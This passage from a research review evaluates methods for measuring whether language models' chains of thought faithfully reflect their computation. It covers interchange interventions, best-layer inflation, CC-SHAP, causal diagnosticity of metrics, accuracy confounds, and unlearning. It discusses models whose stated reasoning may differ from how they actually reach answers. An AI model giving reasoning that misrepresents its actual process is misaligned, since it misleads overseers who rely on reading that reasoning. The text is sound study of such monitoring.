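4. The map looks for two positive numbers with a product of 20 and a difference of 1. They are 4 and 5, and it writes them into the site.
5. The network adds 4 and 5 and outputs 9.

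The prediction is correct for every pair of positive numbers, even though the map does all the multiplication and the network does none. The map can multiply them because the site still contains both numbers. If an earlier layer had discarded one, no map could recover it from that site. Testing on new problems wouldn't expose the mistake, because the map is a general rule and doesn't rely on memorised examples.

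A linear map can't turn two numbers into their product, so restricting the maps to linear ones rules out this particular trick. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, use only linear maps for this reason, citing the result by Sutter and colleagues. They add that a linear swap has a measurable size, which they can compare with the changes that ordinary interchange interventions produce. Results from Wu and colleagues also suggest that the restricted test can still distinguish between hypotheses. When they fitted rotations to Alpaca's price task, their four hypotheses scored from 0.70 to 0.90. If a rotation could fit anything, all four would have scored about the same.

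Sutter and colleagues would reply that the restriction depends on an assumption about how models store information. If a model stores a value non-linearly, a linear search can miss it. More complex maps make such a value easier to find, but they also make a successful intervention weaker evidence, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance the two. This seems right in theory. In practice, a researcher can apply the same kind of map to several rival algorithms and see whether one fits better than the others, though this comparison assumes that the map suits all of them equally well.

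The problem is smaller when a researcher swaps whole activations at a stated step, because the swap uses no learned translation that could carry out the computation itself.

### What one average hides

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to find the inputs on which a hypothesis fails. Like Geiger and colleagues in 2021, they look for a large group of inputs in which swaps work in both directions. They use only inputs that the model handles correctly, and they accept a group, or "bucket", if at least 98% of its pairs pass. They then train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to. This step matters because a group chosen for its successful swaps will always have a high score.

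The first test of the method used a version of GPT-2 small trained to decide whether (A and B) or C is true. Distributed alignment search found a site that seemed to hold the model's final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 0.78. The inputs grouped as successful were mostly cases where "A and B" was false. In those cases the final answer is the same as C, so a site that holds only C looks as if it holds the answer.

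The observed IIA of 0.78 also fits this explanation. Suppose the site holds only C, and A, B and C are each independently true half the time. When C is true in the source, which happens in 50% of swaps, the prediction and the output are both "true". When C is false in the source, they match only if "A and B" has the same value in both inputs, which has a probability of (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 62.5%. The expected IIA is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 ≈ 0.81. A site can therefore score fairly high while missing half of the computation.

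The second test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The prompt lists ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and asks a question about one of them. The hypothesis is that the model finds the answer by storing the position of that statement in the list. Only 24% of pairs were interchangeable. The hypothesis worked for the first three statements and the last one, but mostly failed for the six in between. On new prompts, a classifier that used the position selected a group with an IIA of 90%, and one that used features from a sparse autoencoder selected a group with an IIA of 98%.

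In the third test, Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that represents the language spoken in a city. IIA on unseen examples was 14.3%, but it was around 98% within one bucket of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities. These high scores are weak evidence that the subspace represents language, because swapping the language between two cities that share a language should change nothing, so a site with no effect would also pass. The researchers conclude that the learned subspace fails to represent language in general.

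The same caution applies to averages over reasoning steps. Kang and colleagues' 39.3% combines the second sum (21.1%) with the first statement of the total (about 50%). The average leaves out the step of copying 511 from one sum to the next, where the model followed a change every time. Including that step would have raised the average without any change in the model.

### Choosing the layer afterwards

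Researchers often test many layers and report the best score, which tends to be too high. Suppose patching has a true success rate of 50% at each of 30 layers, and a researcher tries 100 swaps per layer. Each score then has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average, or about 60%. With 1,000 swaps per layer, it would be about 53%. The inflation is usually smaller in practice because neighbouring layers tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. Scoring the chosen layer on new problems removes the inflation.

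Controls need the same search over layers as the intervention being tested. If the researcher reports the best result from 30 layers for the step's own tokens but tests random positions at only one layer, part of the difference between the two results will come from having tried more layers.

An activation intervention can mislead when results really differ between layers, and more data doesn't fix this. On GPT-OSS-20B's second sum, patches in the middle layers mostly gave the counterfactual answer, while patches in the earliest layers mostly gave the original. A researcher would conclude that the model uses the step if they reported only a middle layer, and that it doesn't if they reported only the first. Reporting every layer shows that the result depends on the layer patched.

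The best layer's score is a reasonable way to judge whether any layer carries the step's value, provided it is measured on new problems. It is less suitable for comparison with a test that involves no choice of layer. For example, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's patching score for Qwen3-1.7B comes from the best middle layer, but text editing involves no such choice. If choosing the best layer inflated the patching score, the real gap between the two tests is wider than the 12.8 points they measured.

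## Have the measures been checked against reasoning known to be unfaithful?

When text editing and patching disagree about a step, neither result shows which test is right. To check a measure of faithfulness, a researcher needs explanations whose faithfulness they already know. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, and nobody can yet tell from a large model's parameters. Researchers have therefore either compared measures with one another or built cases where they have good reason to think they know why a model gives its answer.

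### Do text tests measure faithfulness at all?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests based on editing text measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together. A model's answers and explanations could agree even if entirely separate parameters produced them. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They also say that a model could contradict itself while using the same parameters both times, which makes it doubtful that self-consistency is even necessary.

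The objection is strongest for explanations written after the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the answer can depend on it. If editing the chain of thought changes the answer, the text had some causal effect. This is stronger evidence than agreement between outputs, but it does not show how the model used the text.

Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests and one new measure on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 items per task. Their paraphrase test counts an explanation as faithful if the answer stays the same, while their mistake test counts it as faithful if the answer changes. On e-SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, their pass rates imply these shares of changed answers:

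| Model | Changed by rewording | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 58% |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 29% | 18% |
| Llama 2 13B | 42% | 31% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 46% | 38% |
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 41% | 26% |
| Falcon 7B | 1% | 5% |
| Falcon 7B, chat | 50% | 30% |
| Falcon 40B | 12% | 3% |
| Falcon 40B, chat | 49% | 52% |
| GPT-2 | 0% | 0% |

The two columns have a correlation of about 0.89, so models that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other. Both tests seem to have mostly measured how easily a model changes its answer. GPT-2 never changed its answer, so it got a perfect score on the paraphrasing test and zero on the mistakes test, as one would expect of a model that ignores its reasoning.

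In seven of the 11 models, rewording changed more answers than a mistake did. Some of this is probably chance, since Parcalabescu and Frank found that results varied a lot between runs because the models sampled new explanations each time. The models were also close to guessing, with 32% to 42% accuracy with reasoning on a three-option task, so these results may not carry over to models that can solve the problems.

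Different measures also give conflicting results for the same explanation. In Zaman and Srivastava's study of hints, many chains of thought that were classed as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful under other metrics, including more than half of them in some models.

### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure is CC-SHAP, which Yeo and colleagues also used. It calculates the input's contributions to the answer and to the explanation as Shapley values, which divide a joint effect among the parts that produced it. Suppose a model gives the correct perimeter of the triangle a probability of 0.1 when both leg lengths are hidden, 0.3 when it sees only the 5, 0.2 when it sees only the 12, and 0.9 when it sees both. The Shapley value of each number is its average effect over the two orders in which the numbers could appear:

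- For the 5, this is ½ × [(0.3 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.2)] = 0.45.
- For the 12, it is ½ × [(0.2 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.3)] = 0.35.

The two values add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. CC-SHAP then turns them into shares, here 0.56 and 0.44. It calculates shares in the same way for every token of the explanation and averages them. If those averages are 0.2 and 0.8, the score is the cosine similarity between the two lists, which is 0.79. A score of 1 means that the answer and the explanation depend on the input in the same proportions, and the lowest possible score is −1. Real inputs have too many combinations of tokens to try, so the researchers sample some, which still takes about four minutes per example.

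On e-SNLI, the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral had higher CC-SHAP scores than the base versions. For chains of thought, Mistral scored −0.11 in the base version and 0.18 in the chat version. The Falcon models didn't follow this pattern, and scores showed no trend with model size.

Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP works well even for weak models like GPT-2, whose answers don't respond to edits. GPT-2's chain-of-thought score on e-SNLI was indeed 0.00. But on ComVE, where the model picks which of two sentences defies common sense, GPT-2 scored 0.35, higher than any other model on any of the three tasks in the main results. Its accuracy on ComVE was 49%, and guessing would give 50%, so it is hard to see how the high score could be a sign of good reasoning.

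The objection to text tests also applies to CC-SHAP. Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that it, too, measures self-consistency, but argue that it is at least closer to the model's inner workings. Even that claim seems too strong, because the method hides parts of the input and records the output probabilities. Two models that always gave the same probabilities would get the same CC-SHAP score, even if one looked up its answers and the other calculated them. A faithful explanation also doesn't have to score close to 1. In the triangle problem, the unit "cm" could affect the wording of every step and have almost no effect on the number 30.

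The activation test by Yeo and colleagues uses the model's internal computations, but these don't provide labels for whether the reasoning is faithful. Without those labels, researchers still have to judge which result to believe when the test disagrees with CC-SHAP.

### Same answer, different reasons

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tried to label explanations as faithful or unfaithful by editing a model's knowledge. One edit changes Rihanna's profession to researcher, and another changes it to lawyer. Both edited models should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" should be faithful for the first model and unfaithful for the second.

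They give one edited model both explanations and check whether a metric scores the fitting one higher. The share of pairs where it does is the metric's causal diagnosticity:

D = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[F(uᵢ) > F(vᵢ)].

Here F is the metric's score, uᵢ is the explanation that fits the edited model, and vᵢ is the one that doesn't. Choosing at random would give 0.5.

The main experiment used synthetic explanations, not ones the models had written, and covered four tasks: checking facts, counting objects of a given type, completing analogies about cities and countries, and answering StrategyQA questions that combine several facts. Most metrics scored an explanation by how far the answer's probability moved after a change to the text. Simulatability instead measures whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer. In each cell, the first score is for Qwen2.5-7B and the second for Gemma-2-9B:

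| Metric | Facts | Counting | Analogies | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explanation after the answer* | | | | |
| CC-SHAP | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.438 / 0.658 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.502 / 0.512 |
| *Chain of thought* | | | | |
| Cutting it short | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Replacing it with filler | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
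| Adding mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.442 / 0.488 |

Paraphrasing came last among the chain-of-thought metrics in Zaman and Srivastava's overall ranking, and it scored below 0.5 in four of the eight cases. Filler came first and was the only metric significantly above 0.5 on every task for both models.

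But this is weak evidence against paraphrase consistency. The paraphrase test is meant to detect information hidden in the wording, and neither explanation contains any. Both are short, plain sentences. One gives the wrong reason, but there is little basis for expecting it to be more sensitive to rewording than the other.

The paraphrase score also differs from paraphrase consistency because it rewards added confidence as well as stability. If p is the answer's probability before rewording and p′ its probability afterwards, the score is 1 − (p − p′). A rewording that raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.9 scores 1.3, while one that changes nothing scores 1. A simpler version, which only checks whether the answer stays the same, is closer to paraphrase consistency. For Qwen, its diagnosticity was between 0.501 and 0.571, close to chance on every task.

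Some of the paraphrases were poor too. In one published example, the question is whether *The Hunger Games* was P. G. Wodehouse's favourite book. The original explanation included the fact that he died before it was published, yet the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.59. The rewriter, a small Llama model, added that the book couldn't have been his favourite and that the best answer was no, which is more like a hint than a paraphrase. The probability of "yes" then fell to 0.36.

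When Qwen wrote the explanations itself, paraphrasing moved from last place to first, with scores of 0.596, 0.534, 0.510 and 0.670. Qwen's explanations for analogies and counting often didn't reflect the edits, so the labels for those tasks are less reliable. Still, the change shows how much a metric's ranking can depend on the source of the explanations.

### What the best metric was measuring

Filler may succeed by measuring the model's confidence rather than the explanation's faithfulness. Its score is the answer's probability with the explanation minus the answer's probability with filler. In one variant, Zaman and Srivastava replaced every explanation with the same three symbols. If the model gives the same answer with both explanations being compared, the second probability is the same for both and cancels out. The higher score then goes to whichever explanation makes the model more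 confident.

The results fit this account. On fact-checking, Qwen scored 0.948 in this variant with all five kinds of filler symbol, as we would expect if the filler made no difference.

The edit in the main experiment was also just a new fact added to the prompt. The explanation that fits the edit repeats that fact, and the other explanation contradicts it. A model might well be more confident when its prompt and the explanation agree, regardless of how it produces its answer.

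Zaman and Srivastava also tried MEMIT, a method that edits facts by changing the model's parameters. Filler's score for Qwen on fact-checking fell from 0.828 to 0.498. The drop could mean that filler had only detected agreement with the prompt, but the MEMIT edits were also much less successful on this task. On analogies, where the MEMIT edits worked better than the prompt edits, filler's score rose from 0.561 to 0.768.

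To check their edits, the researchers compared how predictable each explanation was to the edited model. With facts added to the prompt, the fitting explanation was more predictable in nearly all fact-checking pairs but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs. The analogy labels may therefore often be wrong, perhaps because the added facts don't override what models have learned about famous capitals. This makes it hard to interpret CC-SHAP's analogy scores of 0.318 for one model and 0.939 for the other.

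Larger models didn't give clearer results. On analogies, filler scored 0.934, 0.358 and 0.218 with Qwen models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. On counting, paraphrasing scored 0.386, 0.117 and 0.137 with the same models. Scores this far below 0.5 mean that the metric reliably rates the explanation labelled unfaithful as the more faithful one, which noise alone wouldn't produce.

None of the metrics in this benchmark intervenes on activations, so it provides no check on intervention accuracy.

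### Faithfulness or accuracy?

A metric can also track something other than faithfulness. To study many model sizes without much compute, Lanham and colleagues counted how often a model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, and treated more agreement as a sign of less faithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated this with three families of open models. Agreement rose with size in the Llama 2 family. In the Pythia family, it fell and then rose, as in the original experiment, but the turning point came at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion.

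Agreement can be high for an uninteresting reason. Weak models often favour one letter, such as A, whatever the options say, so they give the same answer with and without reasoning. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by asking each question twice without reasoning, with the options in a different order, and measuring how often the model picked the same letter. They then divided agreement by this rate:

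corrected score = agreement with and without reasoning / same letter after shuffling.

Accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the original metric but 74% of the variation in the corrected one. Bentham and colleagues take this strong link as a reason to doubt that the metric measures faithfulness.

Part of the link comes from the correction, though. Here is what the formula gives for three imaginary models on questions with four options:

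| Model | Agreement | Same letter after shuffling | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Always right, with or without reasoning | 100% | 25% | 4 |

When the options are reordered, a model that knows the answer chooses the correct option under its new letter, so its rate in the third column is low and its corrected score is high. The formula would therefore make the corrected score correlate with accuracy even if accuracy were unrelated to faithfulness. The 2.5% figure also means that the original metric was not simply measuring accuracy across these models.

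Bentham and colleagues' broader concern is still valid. If a model is right 95% of the time both with and without reasoning, its answers must agree on at least 90% of questions. The same bound applies to paraphrase consistency, so a high score from a strong model may reflect little more than its accuracy.

Bentham and colleagues add that a larger model's parameters may already contain the knowledge in its chain of thought, which would also raise its agreement.

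### Consistent steps in a small trained model

Another approach is to train a model from scratch and control every example it learns from. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, small transformers learn to solve arithmetic problems with one written step. Numbers wrap around at 97, so a correct chain runs from 2 × 9 − 19 to 18 − 19 and then to 96. The study defines faithfulness in two ways:

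- **Consistency-based:** for every problem, the model writes the correct step and the correct answer.
- **Intervention-based:** the model writes the correct step for every problem, and if someone replaces that step, the answer follows from the new step alone.

If a model always writes the correct step and always works out its answer from whatever step is there, its own chains will be correct throughout. But a model could produce identical chains without using the step, by writing 18 − 19 and then calculating 96 directly from 2 × 9 − 19. Changing the step to 30 − 19 distinguishes the two, because a model that uses the step answers 11 and one that skips it answers 96.

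Consistency here means agreement with the correct steps, not paraphrase consistency. The chains can't be paraphrased, because their vocabulary contains only numbers, three operators and an arrow.

A model could fit error-free chains perfectly either by using the written step or by skipping it and calculating from the problem. The models trained on such chains learned to use the step. The researchers then put random errors into the written steps of the training examples. Above a certain error rate, which depended on how many errors the problems contained, the models switched to calculating from the problem. The researchers suggest that training favours the simpler rule, and using the step takes one operation while skipping it takes two. When they made the problems longer, so that skipping took three operations, the models switched only at a higher error rate.

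When 1% of problems and 10% of steps contained errors, a single model used the step early in training but skipped it by the end. In between, it answered correctly when the step matched the problem but almost at random when they conflicted.

At this middle stage, a test that only counts changed answers could wrongly suggest that the model uses the step. Replacing the step would nearly always change the answer, but rarely to the one that follows from the replacement. A measure that requires the counterfactual answer, 11 in the example, would detect this.

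The researchers replaced written steps, not activations, so the study does not check activation interventions. The networks had only three layers, and it is uncertain whether the error thresholds have any counterpart in large models.

### Benchmarks for activation interventions

To validate intervention accuracy, researchers need networks whose internal variables they already know. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, comes closest to providing this. In one of its two tracks, researchers start with a causal model of a task and use a method to locate its variables in a language model's activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons, so finding no effect from swapping such features is weak evidence that a variable is absent.

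*MIB* scores methods for finding a variable in a network by their interchange intervention accuracy, so it can rank the methods but doesn't test whether the score itself is trustworthy. Its causal models are hypotheses about trained networks, and a flexible enough alignment can score well even if the network doesn't use the hypothesised algorithm. The tasks also call for short answers, so there is no chain of thought to compare with the activations.

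Makelov and colleagues built a three-unit network by hand, so its true process is known exactly. A patch gave the predicted output through a unit that is always zero in normal runs, which shows that a successful intervention can point to the wrong pathway.

### Removing a step from the parameters

In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek and colleagues (2025) trained a model to forget the information in one step of its chain of thought, then checked whether its answer changed. They did not edit the text or the activations. On multiple-choice questions that require several facts, forgetting a key step often changed the answer. The reasoning that models wrote afterwards could also support a different answer.

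Unlearning can support an explanation that a test based on editing the text would reject. Suppose a model outputs that Aristotle didn't use a laptop because he died more than two thousand years before laptops existed. If making the model unlearn when he lived changes its answer, the original answer probably depended on that fact. This could be true even if the model never used the written sentence. Editing the sentence would then have no effect on the answer, so the reasoning would look unfaithful even though it gave the right reason.

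Unlearning works only for information stored in the parameters, so it can't be used on the lookup problems with invented words, where the facts are all in the prompt. The answer may also change because unlearning damaged related knowledge, or stay the same because the model didn't fully forget the fact or had another way to reach the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava see unlearning as a first step towards metrics that show which part of an explanation is unfaithful. Their knowledge edits could in principle test unlearning too. After an edit that makes Rihanna a researcher, unlearning that claim should change the model's reasoning, but unlearning the claim that she is a lawyer should not. The edit would have to be in the parameters, because a model can't unlearn a sentence that is still in its prompt.
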